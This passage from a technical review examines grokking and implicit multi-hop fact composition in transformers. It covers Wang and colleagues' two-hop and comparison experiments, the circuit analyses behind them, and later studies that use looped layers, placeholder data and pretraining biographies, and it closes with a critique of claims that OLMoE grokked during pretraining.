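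They then set aside 5% of the atomic facts, or 2,000. The training set contains all 40,000 atomic facts, plus a random selection of the inferred facts that follow from the other 38,000. This allows two tests:

- The in-distribution test uses the remaining inferred facts from the 38,000. The network has seen both atomic facts, and has usually seen each of them in other combinations, but it has never seen this pair together.
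- The out-of-distribution test uses inferred facts that follow from the 2,000. The network has seen both atomic facts, but only on their own.

The most important quantity is r, the ratio of inferred facts in training to the 38,000 atomic facts behind them. In the main run r was 7.2, which gives about 274,000 inferred facts. A bridge entity has 19 usable facts on average, so each atomic fact can begin about 19 combinations. This limits r to about 19, so training in the main run included about 38% of the possible combinations.

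The training loss covered only the final entity of each fact, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026) warn in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that results from answer-only training may not apply to language models.

### Fitted in 14,000 steps, general after 700,000

The network had 8 layers and the same design as GPT-2, an early language model. Wang and colleagues trained it from scratch using the AdamW optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.1 and 512 examples per step.

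Training accuracy passed 99% at around 14,000 steps. By then, accuracy on new in-distribution combinations had not exceeded 9.2%, though this is far above chance, so the network was already generalizing a little. Accuracy on new combinations kept rising and was almost perfect by roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many as the network took to fit the training data. One pass through the training set takes about 610 steps, so the network had seen each fact about 23 times when it fitted the data and more than 1,100 times by step 700,000.

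Out of distribution, nothing happened. Wang and colleagues continued training to 2 million steps and saw no sign of improvement.

The conference version of *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* has no error bars or extensive repeat runs, though preliminary checks suggested that the results were robust to randomness. In the grammar experiments, networks that differed only in their random seed sometimes learned opposite rules, so the exact step counts here may not be reliable. But the gap between 14,000 and 700,000 steps is probably too large for ordinary variation between runs to explain.

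### Two ways to look inside

As a transformer processes a question, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token's position. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into logits. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a hidden state from an earlier layer. If "Michelle" gets the highest logit at a middle layer, the hidden state there contains information about Michelle in a readable form.

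Information can be present without having any effect on the answer, so Wang and colleagues also used causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run the network on a question, such as "Barack, wife, born in", and record every hidden state.
2. Change one token so that the answer changes, for example "wife" to "mother", and record the states again.
3. Run the original question once more, but replace a single hidden state with its counterpart from the changed run, and let the remaining layers finish.

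The causal strength of a state is the share of questions for which this replacement changes the answer. Any change counts, so a high value means that the state affects the answer, but not necessarily that the network now gives the birth year of Barack's mother. Wang and colleagues applied both methods to 300 training questions at many points in a run with r = 9.0.

### The two-hop circuit

The circuit found after grokking divides at layer 5. The lower layers use "Barack" and "wife" to look up the first fact and place "Michelle" at the position of "wife". Meanwhile, "born in" stays at its own position, and changing "Barack" or "wife" does not yet affect its state at layer 5. The upper layers then combine "Michelle" and "born in" to look up the second fact and produce "1964".

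"Michelle" was already readable at layer 5 when the network had only just fitted its training data. This doesn't show that the network was using the bridge to answer two-hop questions. A transformer of this type processes text from left to right, so its state at "wife" can't depend on what comes next and is the same as when it answers the atomic question "Barack, wife". Training requires the network to answer that question correctly, so the bridge has to become available at that position eventually.

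Causal tracing provides evidence that the network comes to use the bridge. Replacing the state that contained "Michelle" had very little effect on the final answer at the start of the delay, but a large effect by the end. The second relation also became much easier to read at its own position in layer 5. Both changes suggest that the second lookup forms during the delay. Wang and colleagues infer that the network had mostly memorized its two-hop answers until then, mapping the three input tokens directly to the tail entity.

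The causal strengths changed smoothly, as in modular addition. But the account of the early phase is open to dispute, because *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that transformers with reused layers follow the same reasoning path on in-distribution questions before and after grokking.

### Counting the stored facts

Wang and colleagues attribute the late switch to circuit efficiency. They compare the memorizing circuit with the two-hop circuit by counting the facts each has to store.

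Let A be the number of atomic facts that the network sees in combinations. The memorizing circuit stores all A of them, because the network also has to answer atomic questions, and it stores each of the rA inferred facts separately. That makes (1 + r)A. The two-hop circuit stores the A atomic facts in the lower layers. The upper layers can't reach back to those, so they need their own copy of every fact that serves as a second hop, which adds at most another A. The total is at most 2A, however many inferred facts are in the training set. (Both circuits also have to store the 2,000 facts that never appear in combinations, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

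With A = 38,000, the count gives:

| Ratio r | Facts stored by memorizing | Facts stored by the circuit, at most | Memorizing compared with the circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76,000 | 76,000 | equal |
| 3.6 | 174,800 | 76,000 | 2.3 times |
| 7.2 | 311,600 | 76,000 | 4.1 times |
| 18 | 722,000 | 76,000 | 9.5 times |

The break-even ratio is r = 1, where (1 + r)A equals 2A. Above it, the two-hop circuit needs fewer facts, and its advantage grows with r. This fits the finding that networks generalize sooner at higher ratios.

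The number of stored facts is only a proxy for efficiency, which Varma and colleagues define by parameter norm. Wang and colleagues do not report the norm. Two circuits that store the same number of facts could need quite different norms, for instance if looking up a fact from a hidden state takes larger weights than looking it up from an input token. So the break-even point measured by norm could be well above or below r = 1.

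*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) gives some independent support for the idea that a network stores each fact twice. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose trained transformers of different sizes on questions about invented people. Earlier work had found that transformers can store up to about 2 bits of information per parameter, so they tested which method of answering two-hop questions best fitted that limit: memorizing every answer, storing each fact twice, or storing it once and using it twice. Storing each fact twice fitted best, though imperfectly, since their networks reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts. They also could not find the bridge entity with classifiers trained on the hidden states, even in networks that otherwise behaved as if they had the two-hop circuit.

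Johnston and colleagues also found that networks do not always learn the method that needs less information. They gave each person four relations instead of 17 and trained on ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question. By their formulas, memorizing the two-hop answers should take roughly twice as much information as storing each fact twice. Yet some very small networks memorized two-hop answers until they ran out of capacity, hardly learned the single facts, and never generalized. Johnston and colleagues suggest that these networks got stuck because learning the single facts would have required first giving up memorized answers, which would have raised the loss.

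The network of Wang and colleagues had far more capacity. Its layers contain about 57 million parameters, which at 2 bits each could hold about 113 million bits. Picking one of 2,000 entities takes about 11 bits, so memorizing all 312,000 facts takes about 3.4 million. By this rough estimate, the network could have stored the entire training set about thirty times over, yet it still switched to the two-hop circuit. A shortage of capacity can't explain the switch, so something else must favor the more compact solution, and weight decay is the obvious candidate.

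### Is it the amount of data or its makeup?

Based on two experiments, Wang and colleagues argue that how a network generalizes depends on the distribution of its training data, not the amount of data.

In one experiment, the researchers kept the number of entities at 2,000 and varied the ratio. The conference version labels the six values as 3.6, 5.4, 7.2, 9.0, 12.6 and 18. The network generalized sooner at higher ratios. At 18, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data, so there was hardly any delay. This resembles modular addition, where the delay also disappears when the training set covers most of the table.

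A higher ratio also means more training data, so this experiment can't separate their effects. In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues fixed the ratio at 9.0 and used 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 entities. The gap between the training and test curves, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same. A pass over five times as many facts takes five times as many steps, so the gap was longer in steps for the larger datasets. Accuracy out of distribution stayed at zero.

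Wang and colleagues present the result as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size. It does correct the version in which a fixed number of examples separates memorizing from generalizing on every task, but it doesn't contradict the theory of Varma and colleagues, in which each task has its own critical size. Adding entities changes the task because the two-hop circuit has more atomic facts to store. On the storage count, (1 + r)A and 2A both grow in proportion to A, so which is larger depends only on r. For any given set of atomic facts, the critical number of inferred facts is still A, which is 38,000 with 2,000 entities and 190,000 with 10,000. Stating the critical size as a ratio covers all of these tasks at once, and they themselves use circuit efficiency to explain why size alone has no effect.

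The experiments don't fully test this argument. Every entity has 20 facts regardless of the number of entities, so fixing the ratio at 9.0 also fixes the share of possible combinations that the network sees, at about 47%. That share could explain the results equally well. The lowest ratio tested was 3.6, at which memorizing still requires storing more than twice as many facts as the circuit does. The study did not train a network below the break-even point to see whether it keeps memorizing, or test for ungrokking by continuing training on fewer inferred facts.

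### Facts that never served as a second hop

The layout of the circuit explains why the network fails out of distribution even after 2 million steps. Suppose that "Anna's boss is Carl" and "Carl's birthplace is Oslo" are among the 2,000 facts that appear only on their own. When the network is asked for the birthplace of Anna's boss, its lower layers find Carl, because they store every atomic fact. Wang and colleagues found that the bridge entity and the second relation were both in their usual places at layer 5. The upper layers then have to look up Carl's birthplace in their own store, but it isn't there, because that store contains only facts that served as second hops in training.

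More training doesn't help, because the network already answers every atomic question from the lower layers, and no training question requires a copy of Carl's birthplace in the upper layers. If weight decay acts as circuit efficiency supposes, the same pressure that moves the network off its table of memorized answers would also work against a second copy, since the copy would add to the norm without lowering the loss on any example.

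If the problem is the lack of a second copy, a network that can use the same store for both hops should avoid it. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave the first four layers the same weights as the last four, with r = 12.6. This network learned to combine facts it had seen only on their own, though much more slowly than it learned new in-distribution combinations. By the storage count, it needs only A facts for both hops, half as many as the ordinary circuit.

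Later work supports this explanation of the failure but suggests that reusing layers does not always fix it. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) got an ordinary transformer to succeed by also showing it the atomic facts in the position of a second hop. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, a transformer that reuses its layers answered almost none of these questions, but they trained it on far fewer combinations per fact.

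### Comparing two facts instead of chaining them

Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on a second task, comparing two entities. The atomic facts give the value of an attribute, such as "Anna's age is 12". The inferred facts are comparisons, such as "In age, Anna is younger than Carl". Each of 1,000 entities has 20 attributes, which makes 20,000 atomic facts, and each attribute has 20 possible values. The researchers kept 10% of the atomic facts out of the training comparisons, so the network saw those facts only on their own.

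With r = 7.2, the network again generalized well only after long training. It also succeeded out of distribution, on comparisons between entities whose values for that attribute it had never compared in training. Guessing can't explain its high scores, although guessing is easier here than in the two-hop task. Two random values are equal only 5% of the time, so a network that always answered "younger" would be right almost half the time.

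Both tasks require two facts, but only the two-hop task requires the result of the first lookup to begin the second. In a comparison, the lower layers find Anna's age at the position of "Anna" and Carl's age at the position of "Carl". The network prepares the three possible answers (younger, older or the same age) at the position of the attribute. The upper layers compare the two ages and select one of these answers.

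The network does every lookup in its lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. Facts that it saw only on their own are stored with all the others, and the upper layers can compare any two values they receive. Causal tracing and the logit lens again indicated a gradual change. The three possible answers were readable throughout the delay, while the two values gradually became readable and the first entity's value gained influence over the answer.

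The best evidence for the explanation of the out-of-distribution failure comes from comparing the tasks. The transformer's design and the structure of the training sets were the same across tasks, but the transformer failed only on the task that needs a second copy of the facts.

### Weight decay, model size and names

Wang and colleagues varied several other features of the two-hop experiment, including weight decay. With r = 9.0, they compared decays of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and stronger decay made the network generalize sooner. Circuit efficiency predicts this, but so does any account in which decay determines how quickly the network generalizes. All of these runs used some decay, so they don't show whether the network needs it to generalize. Wang and colleagues expect gradient descent's own tendencies to contribute as well.

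The weight decay was at least strong enough to matter. If the learning rate stayed constant after the brief warm-up, a decay of 0.1 would by itself shrink the weights to 37% of their size in 100,000 steps, one-seventh of the main run's length.

Wang and colleagues also compared the 8-layer network with wider networks of 24 and 36 layers, at ratios of 5.4, 9.0 and 18. The largest has roughly twelve times as many parameters in its layers as the smallest. The larger networks needed fewer steps, and they saw no qualitative change in how the networks generalized. This is a fair test at the ratio of 18, where there is little delay, but a weak one at the lower ratios. The published curves stop by about 30,000 steps, while the 8-layer network at r = 7.2 took hundreds of thousands of steps to generalize. These curves can't show whether a larger network takes more or less time to generalize after it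 has fitted its data.

In a more realistic variation, each entity had a name of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, and different entities could share either part. The network generalized later when more entities shared each part, but it always generalized eventually. In the run with 40 entities to each name part, the surname of the bridge entity became steadily easier to decode from layer 5 during training, and was perfectly decodable after grokking. The need to assemble the bridge entity's full name may partly explain the longer delay.

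### The contest with two language models of 2024

Wang and colleagues also used a harder version of the comparison task to argue for storing facts in weights instead of supplying them in a prompt. They removed the set-aside atomic facts from training and replaced them with comparisons. For example, the network might learn that Anna is younger than Ben, whose age it knows, and that Carl is older than Dora, whose age it also knows. If Ben is younger than Dora, then Anna must be younger than Carl. Answering the test questions by deduction requires finding two suitable go-betweens, like Ben and Dora, among many facts. Each queried entity appears in more than 50 facts, and each go-between in more than 900.

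The grokked transformer scored 99.3%. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the facts as text, scored between 11.3% and 37.3%, while guessing would score 33.3%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered their scores. Wang and colleagues counted Gemini's answer as wrong when it concluded that the question could not be decided, which happened in 70.7% of its step-by-step answers, or 58.7% when it received only the relevant facts.

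The small transformer had probably not learned to search for go-betweens. Fifty comparisons to people of known age usually leave only one possible age for Anna, and Wang and colleagues found that the network had worked out most of these missing values during training, although no training example had one as its answer. It could then answer the test questions with the ordinary comparison circuit.

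The comparison was uneven because one network trained on the 563,000 facts for hundreds of thousands of steps, while the language models read a selection of them once. It is also out of date. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) still found an advantage for facts stored in weights over o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on large arithmetic problems, but newer models are much better at combining facts without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answers 60% of two-hop questions about real facts this way, and *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports a further large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

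## Does the multi-hop result hold beyond the synthetic setup?

The multi-hop result holds in larger models and for facts written as English sentences, but nearly all the evidence comes from invented facts. Later studies agree that an ordinary transformer can learn to combine facts it has seen in other combinations, but fails when the second fact has only appeared on its own. Changes to the training data or the architecture can fix this failure, but long training doesn't.

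### The failure is in the second hop

*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the two-hop experiment of Wang and colleagues with the same network size, number of facts and weight decay. Wang and colleagues had tested only questions in which both facts had appeared in training on their own but never in a two-hop question. Ye and colleagues also tested questions in which this was true of just one fact.

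The network first memorized its training questions, then learned to answer new combinations of familiar facts. Much later, it also learned to answer questions whose first fact (such as "Anna's boss is Carl") it had seen only on its own, but it never learned to answer questions whose second fact (such as "Carl's birthplace is Oslo") it had seen only on its own. The layout of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found predicts this difference.

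In a more direct test, Ye and colleagues trained the network on certain facts on their own and as first hops, but never as second hops. The network failed on questions that needed these facts as second hops and did as well as before on the rest. In the normal setup, facts that appeared more often as second hops became usable earlier.

Ye and colleagues also found that the network still learned to answer new combinations when trained only on two-hop questions, without any single facts, though much later. This is compatible with the storage count. Without single facts, memorizing means storing only the *rA* combined facts, while the circuit still needs at most 2*A*. The break-even ratio therefore rises from 1 to 2, still below their ratio of 7.2.

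Like Wang and colleagues, Ye and colleagues could already read the bridge entity from the hidden state during memorization, in their case 92% of the time. They therefore used a stricter form of causal tracing. They moved the hidden state at the first relation from one question into another and checked whether the network applied the second question's final relation to the first question's bridge. The network almost never did this during memorization, but did once it had begun to generalize. Around the same time, the hidden states for a given bridge entity became more alike, regardless of which fact had led to it.

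The late success with unfamiliar first facts appeared when 20% of the facts occurred only on their own, but not when 50% or 70% did. On three-hop questions, the model again could handle an unfamiliar fact only if it came first. Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the two-hop data. It went through the same stages, but its accuracy on unfamiliar first facts fluctuated widely.

### Facts written as biographies

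In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found the same limit with English text. They trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two groups, and each person's friend and enemy came from their own group. The training text contained separate biographies for both groups, but it combined facts only for the exposed group, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about three-quarters of the exposed group.

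When pretraining included no combined facts, the smallest model answered 97% of single-fact questions about unexposed people but only 1% of two-hop questions. Models with three and six times as many parameters did no better on two-hop questions.

Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of adding facts to the pretraining text. The best raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for exposed people whom the fine-tuning had left out. For unexposed people, accuracy stayed at 1–2% in all nine. The best model still answered 82% of single-fact questions about unexposed people correctly, so forgetting can't explain their low two-hop accuracy. Chaining two such answers with independent errors would have given about two-thirds accuracy.

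The wording of the combined facts also mattered. Training on text that always named the friend in the middle did not teach the models to skip that step, and two-hop accuracy stayed at 2% even for exposed people. When the text left the name out, accuracy reached 54% with English sentences and 71% with bare subject-relation-object triples.

### Longer chains need far more questions

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025), a small GPT-2 model learned chains of two, three and four facts from English sentences. The main dataset has 500 entities in five tiers of 100. Each entity has 20 facts, one for each relation, which link it to entities in the next tier. Every question starts in the bottom tier. The researchers tried training sets of several sizes and counted a model as successful if it reached 80% accuracy on new questions:

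| Hops | Largest training set that failed | Smallest that succeeded | All possible questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | none tested | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 16,000,000 |

The number of training questions needed rose about tenfold with each extra hop. The exact rate is uncertain because the training set sizes tested were far apart and fewer questions might have been enough for the two-hop task. The number of possible questions grows twentyfold per hop, so the successful models were trained on a smaller share of them with each added hop.

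The model needs so much training data mostly because relations can be combined in so many ways. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in the first position and one in the second, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples. It still had to chain four facts, but there were only 40,000 possible questions, as in the two-hop task.

These results also show that the existence of a more compact solution isn't enough by itself to make a model generalize. The three-hop questions draw on only 6,000 facts, so a model that memorizes 100,000 questions stores far more than one that chains facts. Yet with 100,000 questions, accuracy was only 5%. The models trained for 20,000 steps, or 40,000 on the largest task, whereas Wang and colleagues' network took hundreds of thousands of steps to generalize. Some runs may therefore have failed because they ended too early. With 200,000 three-hop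 questions, accuracy rose from 10% at step 5,000 to 95% by the end of training.

Teaching shorter chains first reduced the number of questions needed but did not stop it from growing with the number of hops.

### Adding generated questions to Wikipedia data

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) came closer to real data with 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The dataset has only about one inferred fact for every two atomic facts. They used language models to generate more facts of both kinds, then trained an 8-layer network from scratch for up to 300,000 steps.

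On comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 59% to 96% when the data was expanded from 120 atomic facts and 60 questions to 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions. On questions that chain facts, the data was expanded from 200 facts and 100 questions to 800 facts and 5,000 questions. In-distribution accuracy reached 93%, but out-of-distribution accuracy rose only from 3% to 7%. Wang and colleagues had found the same contrast between comparing and chaining facts. The paper's headline accuracy of 95–100% therefore applies to comparisons, not to multi-hop reasoning in general.

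Abramov and colleagues also say that even false generated facts can strengthen reasoning, but none of their experiments isolates the effect of such facts. Their instructions for generating places specified real locations and countries, and they leave the effect of invented facts on accuracy to future work.

The out-of-distribution test does not settle what the network learned. The paper first defines out-of-distribution questions as those using facts that appear in no training question, but later as those using new combinations of entities and relations. The second definition could include questions that Wang and colleagues call in-distribution. Training could also stop once out-of-distribution accuracy jumped, and the paper reports the best of three runs, both of which favor high scores.

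The comparison task is also easy to solve by other means. Guessing gives about 50% on yes-or-no questions if the answers are balanced, and some place names contain clues to their location. A network that has learned Ontario is in Canada can place "Long Lake, East Ferris, Ontario" without storing a fact about that lake.

The experiment also does not identify a threshold for the ratio of inferred to atomic facts, because it increased the number of facts and questions at the same time. The ratio of 3.6 was only the lowest that Wang and colleagues tested, though Abramov and colleagues treat it as the minimum for slow generalization. Learning was slower and the out-of-distribution gains were modest when full Wikipedia paragraphs replaced short triples.

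### Practicing facts in second position

Venuto and Venuto fixed the out-of-distribution failure in an ordinary transformer by changing only the training data. Normally, a single fact has an entity and a relation in the first two positions, while a two-hop question has its second relation in the third. They added a copy of every fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, as in "blank, Carl, birthplace: Oslo". This puts "birthplace" where it would be in a two-hop question and "Carl" where the circuit would place the bridge.

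With 200 entities and 20 relations, the 8-layer network eventually answered all the out-of-distribution questions. The new data removed the failure, but the improvement still came late.

The placeholder format was not enough by itself. The network failed on the out-of-distribution facts when only they appeared in the format, and partly succeeded when only some of them did. When Venuto and Venuto removed all two-hop training questions, the network could not combine even familiar facts. A plausible explanation is that the upper layers already hold a copy of the familiar facts, and the shared format leads the network to store the other facts there too. But Venuto and Venuto did not look inside the network to check where it stored them.

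They also tried the original scale of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Out-of-distribution accuracy began to rise but had not reached 100% when training ended. They expect it would reach 100% with more training, but they did not have the computing budget to test this.

### A direct link from start to answer

Another change to the data can produce correct two-hop answers without a second lookup. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained transformers on single facts and on an extra task they call the identity bridge, in which the model repeats each bridge entity (given "Carl", it answers "Carl"). The training data contained no two-hop questions, but when there was only one possible first relation, the models answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly.

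Lin and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which each input token adds its own list of scores to the possible outputs. Through training, the input "Carl" comes to raise the score of "Carl" because of the repeating task and the score of "Oslo" because of the birthplace fact. The input "Anna" comes to raise the score of "Carl". The model can keep its weights small by giving "Anna" and "Carl" similar lists, so "Anna" also comes to raise the score of "Oslo". The word "birthplace" adds more to the scores of places than to those of people, so "Oslo" gets the highest score.

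Their proof concerns the solution to

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to *s* ≥ 1 for every training example and every wrong answer,

where θ denotes the weights and *s* is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the wrong one. With the identity bridge, the smallest solution answers every two-hop question correctly; without it, that solution gets them all wrong. This supports the general idea that small weights can favor generalization, but what the model learns is a direct link from Anna to Oslo, not a reusable second step.

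Lin and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they raised the number of first relations from one to nine, both in GPT-2 and in three newer designs. In GPT-2, stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights restored much of the lost accuracy, and the hidden state for "Anna, boss" moved closer to the one for "Carl". Venuto and Venuto adapted the identity bridge to their task, where 20 relations can fill either position. Without two-hop questions in training, their model got no combinations right.

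### Using the same layers more than once

A looped transformer passes its hidden states through the same layers several times, so both hops can use the same store of facts, as in Wang and colleagues' shared-layer network.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) used two-hop data like that of Wang and colleagues to train networks that can run the same layers several times. A four-layer network that ran its layers once failed out of distribution. With two passes it succeeded after about 7,000 epochs, and with four passes it needed only about 2,000 epochs and less computing time. The four-pass network first memorized the training data, then learned to combine facts it had seen in other combinations, and only later combined facts it had seen only on their own. An ordinary 8-layer network that used as much computation as the two-pass network never reached the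 last stage.

Looping also helped with longer chains. In another experiment, Kohli and colleagues used 200 entities and 10 relations, and added longer questions only after the network had learned the shorter ones. The network took over 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four facts, but then fewer than about 8,000 steps for each extra hop, up to 19. They used only 15,000 questions of each length, so they avoided the tenfold growth in data per hop that Yao and colleagues needed. Because they combined looping with a gradual curriculum, comparing the two studies doesn't show how much each contributed.

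More passes at test time even let the networks answer questions with more hops than any in training. One network, trained with eight passes on questions of up to 12 hops, could handle 19 hops, but too many passes made its answers worse.

Looping gives both hops access to the same facts, but the second pass must also recognize the result of the first. Fu, Guo and colleagues (*DiscoLoop*, 2026) used two separate sets of 500 entities, each set with 5,000 facts. They trained a two-pass network on all the facts, but on two-hop questions about the first set only. After 3,000 epochs, it correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first set and 8.3% of those about the second.

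After the first pass, the network gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1. But the hidden state had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the entity's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it as an input. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

Fu and colleagues then changed the hidden state between passes, with no further training. They replaced the state *h* at the bridge position with

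(1 − α)*h* + α*e*

where *e* is the normalized embedding of the entity that *h* makes most likely. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second set rose to 25.9%. With α around 0.5, accuracy on both sets approached 100%. The network had already stored the facts it needed, but its second pass could not reliably use the bridge in the form that the first pass produced.

Their DiscoLoop design builds a similar correction into training. Accuracy on both sets passed 80% soon after epoch 500 and ended near 100%. The design also worked with facts written as English sentences.

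The plain looped network of Fu and colleagues may have done worse than that of Kohli and colleagues because of differences in training. Half of its facts appeared only on their own, compared with 5% for Kohli and colleagues' network. It had two training questions for each fact that could appear in them, compared with about seven. It also processed about a tenth as many examples in total as Kohli and colleagues' four-pass network had by epoch 2,000, so more training might have helped.

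The looped networks also provide some of the clearest evidence that a different computation replaces memorized answers. Early in training, the networks of Fu and colleagues could answer two-hop training questions after one pass, but their accuracy on new questions stayed near zero. When accuracy on new questions rose, one-pass accuracy on the training questions fell sharply. In the plain looped network it ended at 8.8%, while accuracy after both passes was 100%. The experiment did not measure the parameter norm that each method needs, so it shows that the new computation replaced memorization but not that greater efficiency was the cause.

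### Does ordinary text contain enough combined facts?

None of these studies counts the combined facts in a pretraining corpus. The ratio of 0.5 that Abramov and colleagues report is for a set of questions, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary text combines facts. They also derive that if facts link entities at random, the number of two-hop combinations per fact is at most about the average number of facts per entity. If that average were three, a text that stated every possible combination would have a ratio of at most about three.

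An average would also hide whether the text uses each particular fact as a second hop, which matters most. A famous person's birthplace may often appear in sentences about a spouse or colleague, while an obscure person's may appear once. If the results of Ye and Karmim carry over, a language model should combine the famous person's birthplace with other facts more easily. Ordinary text might also help by placing related facts close together. Ye and colleagues cite work by Balesni and colleagues in which models combined two facts much better when both had appeared in the same paragraph. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether such text can replace explicit combinations.

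In tests, pretrained models show some ability to combine facts, but they also use many shortcuts. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which accuracy fell by a factor of nearly three when researchers removed direct associations between the start of a question and its answer. Lin and colleagues found signs of such associations after fine-tuning pretrained models on single facts. When a model became able to answer a two-hop question, it also gave the answer a higher probability after a prompt that left out the middle relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of".

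Other evidence suggests that the model really does look up facts, but too late. Pan and colleagues describe how Biran and colleagues corrected failures by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model another chance to look up the second fact. According to Venuto and Venuto, this recovered the right answer in up to 66% of failed cases.

Recent models such as Gemini 3 Pro score much better on two-hop questions, which shows that some mix of pretraining and later training can teach a model to answer many such questions about real facts. The scores don't show whether the model has learned a general circuit, stored facts in several layers, or learned direct links from its training text. Training on ordinary text probably favors the general circuit for facts that the text often combines, but these studies give no reason to expect the same for facts that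 appear only in isolation.

For new combinations of familiar facts, more examples that combine facts or a better architecture can greatly shorten the training needed. For facts seen only on their own, placeholder data and plain looping still required long training, while DiscoLoop brought the improvement much sooner.

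## Did a 7-billion-parameter language model grok during pretraining?

OLMoE, an openly released language model with about 7 billion parameters, probably didn't grok during pretraining, if grokking means what it does in the arithmetic experiments. Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) report in *Grokking in Pretraining?* that it did. They found that the model's loss on some training passages levelled off long before the model could reliably answer related benchmark questions. But they don't show that OLMoE had memorized those passages, and training continued on new text throughout the delay.

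### When training loss is already test loss

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Each training step computes the loss on a batch of text before adjusting the weights. If no passage repeats, the training loss is therefore a loss on new text, and on average it equals the loss on held-out text from the same sources.

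This removes the gap between training and test performance that usually reveals grokking, just as training on new random sums at every step did in Nanda and colleagues' five-digit addition experiment.

OLMoE was pretrained on about 5.1 trillion tokens, or 1.3 passes over its dataset, according to *OLMoE Open Mixture of Experts Language Models*, an online summary of the model's original paper. Apart from duplicates within the dataset, training repeated no text until it was about 77% complete.

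Li and colleagues redefine grokking as a surge in benchmark performance that starts long after a model's loss on training text has levelled off. They measure generalization with benchmarks rather than test loss because test loss scores the prediction of exact tokens, while a benchmark question may have many acceptable answers. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that this definition relies on training loss alone, and propose a test that tracks which phrases a model has already been trained on.

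The adapted definition compares two different tasks, predicting text and answering questions, while the original compares seen and unseen examples of the same task. A model can improve at one task later than at another without switching from memorizing to a general rule. For example, it may learn the vocabulary and style of math pages long before it can solve the problems on them, because solving problems is harder.

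### Finding a delay with ten checkpoints

Li and colleagues examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000, spaced about 120,000 steps apart. They worked in four domains. For each one, they took 10,000 passages from what they describe as the model's training data, and questions from a benchmark:

| Domain | Training text | Benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Math | math web pages | a pool of math problems |
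| Code | StarCoder, a collection of computer code | HumanEval+ |
| Commonsense | books | CommonsenseQA |
| Chemistry | wiki pages that mention organic chemistry | college chemistry questions from MMLU |

They report 10,000 test examples per domain as well, although HumanEval+ has only 164 different problems.

To decide when the model had memorized a passage, they used the model's cross-entropy loss, ℓ, averaged over the tokens of the passage. A passage counts as memorized from the first checkpoint after which every checkpoint *t* satisfies both

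ℓ(θ_t) ≤ ε and |ℓ(θ_t) − ℓ(θ_T)| ≤ δ

where θ_t denotes the weights at step *t* and *T* is the last checkpoint. The first condition requires a low loss and the second a stable one. Li and colleagues set δ to 0.05. They chose ε separately for each domain so that 20–25% of the passages would count as memorized before the last checkpoint.

Raw checkpoints are bad at following instructions, so the researchers fine-tuned each one lightly before testing it. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, for three passes over a set of instructions and answers. They also used a detection method to find and discard the 10% of test questions that the model was most likely to have seen in training. For each remaining question, they looked for the checkpoint from which the model was consistently right onward, with accuracy above 80% and at most one later error.

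They then grouped the passages by when their loss became stable, and the questions by when the answers did. To match the groups, they converted every passage and question into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and paired groups one to one so that the total similarity was as high as possible. The paper shows four pairs, all from math:

| Loss on the text stable from step | Answers stable from step | Delay in steps |
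| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

Text that took longer to become predictable also had longer delays, which Li and colleagues attribute to its difficulty. In general, benchmark performance was unstable at first and improved steadily only after enough passages had met the memorization criterion. Math and code needed many more such passages than commonsense and chemistry. Li and colleagues call the pattern local grokking because different groups of text level off at different times. They say the single, synchronized switch seen in arithmetic does not occur in language model pretraining.

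### A loss of 2 is not recall

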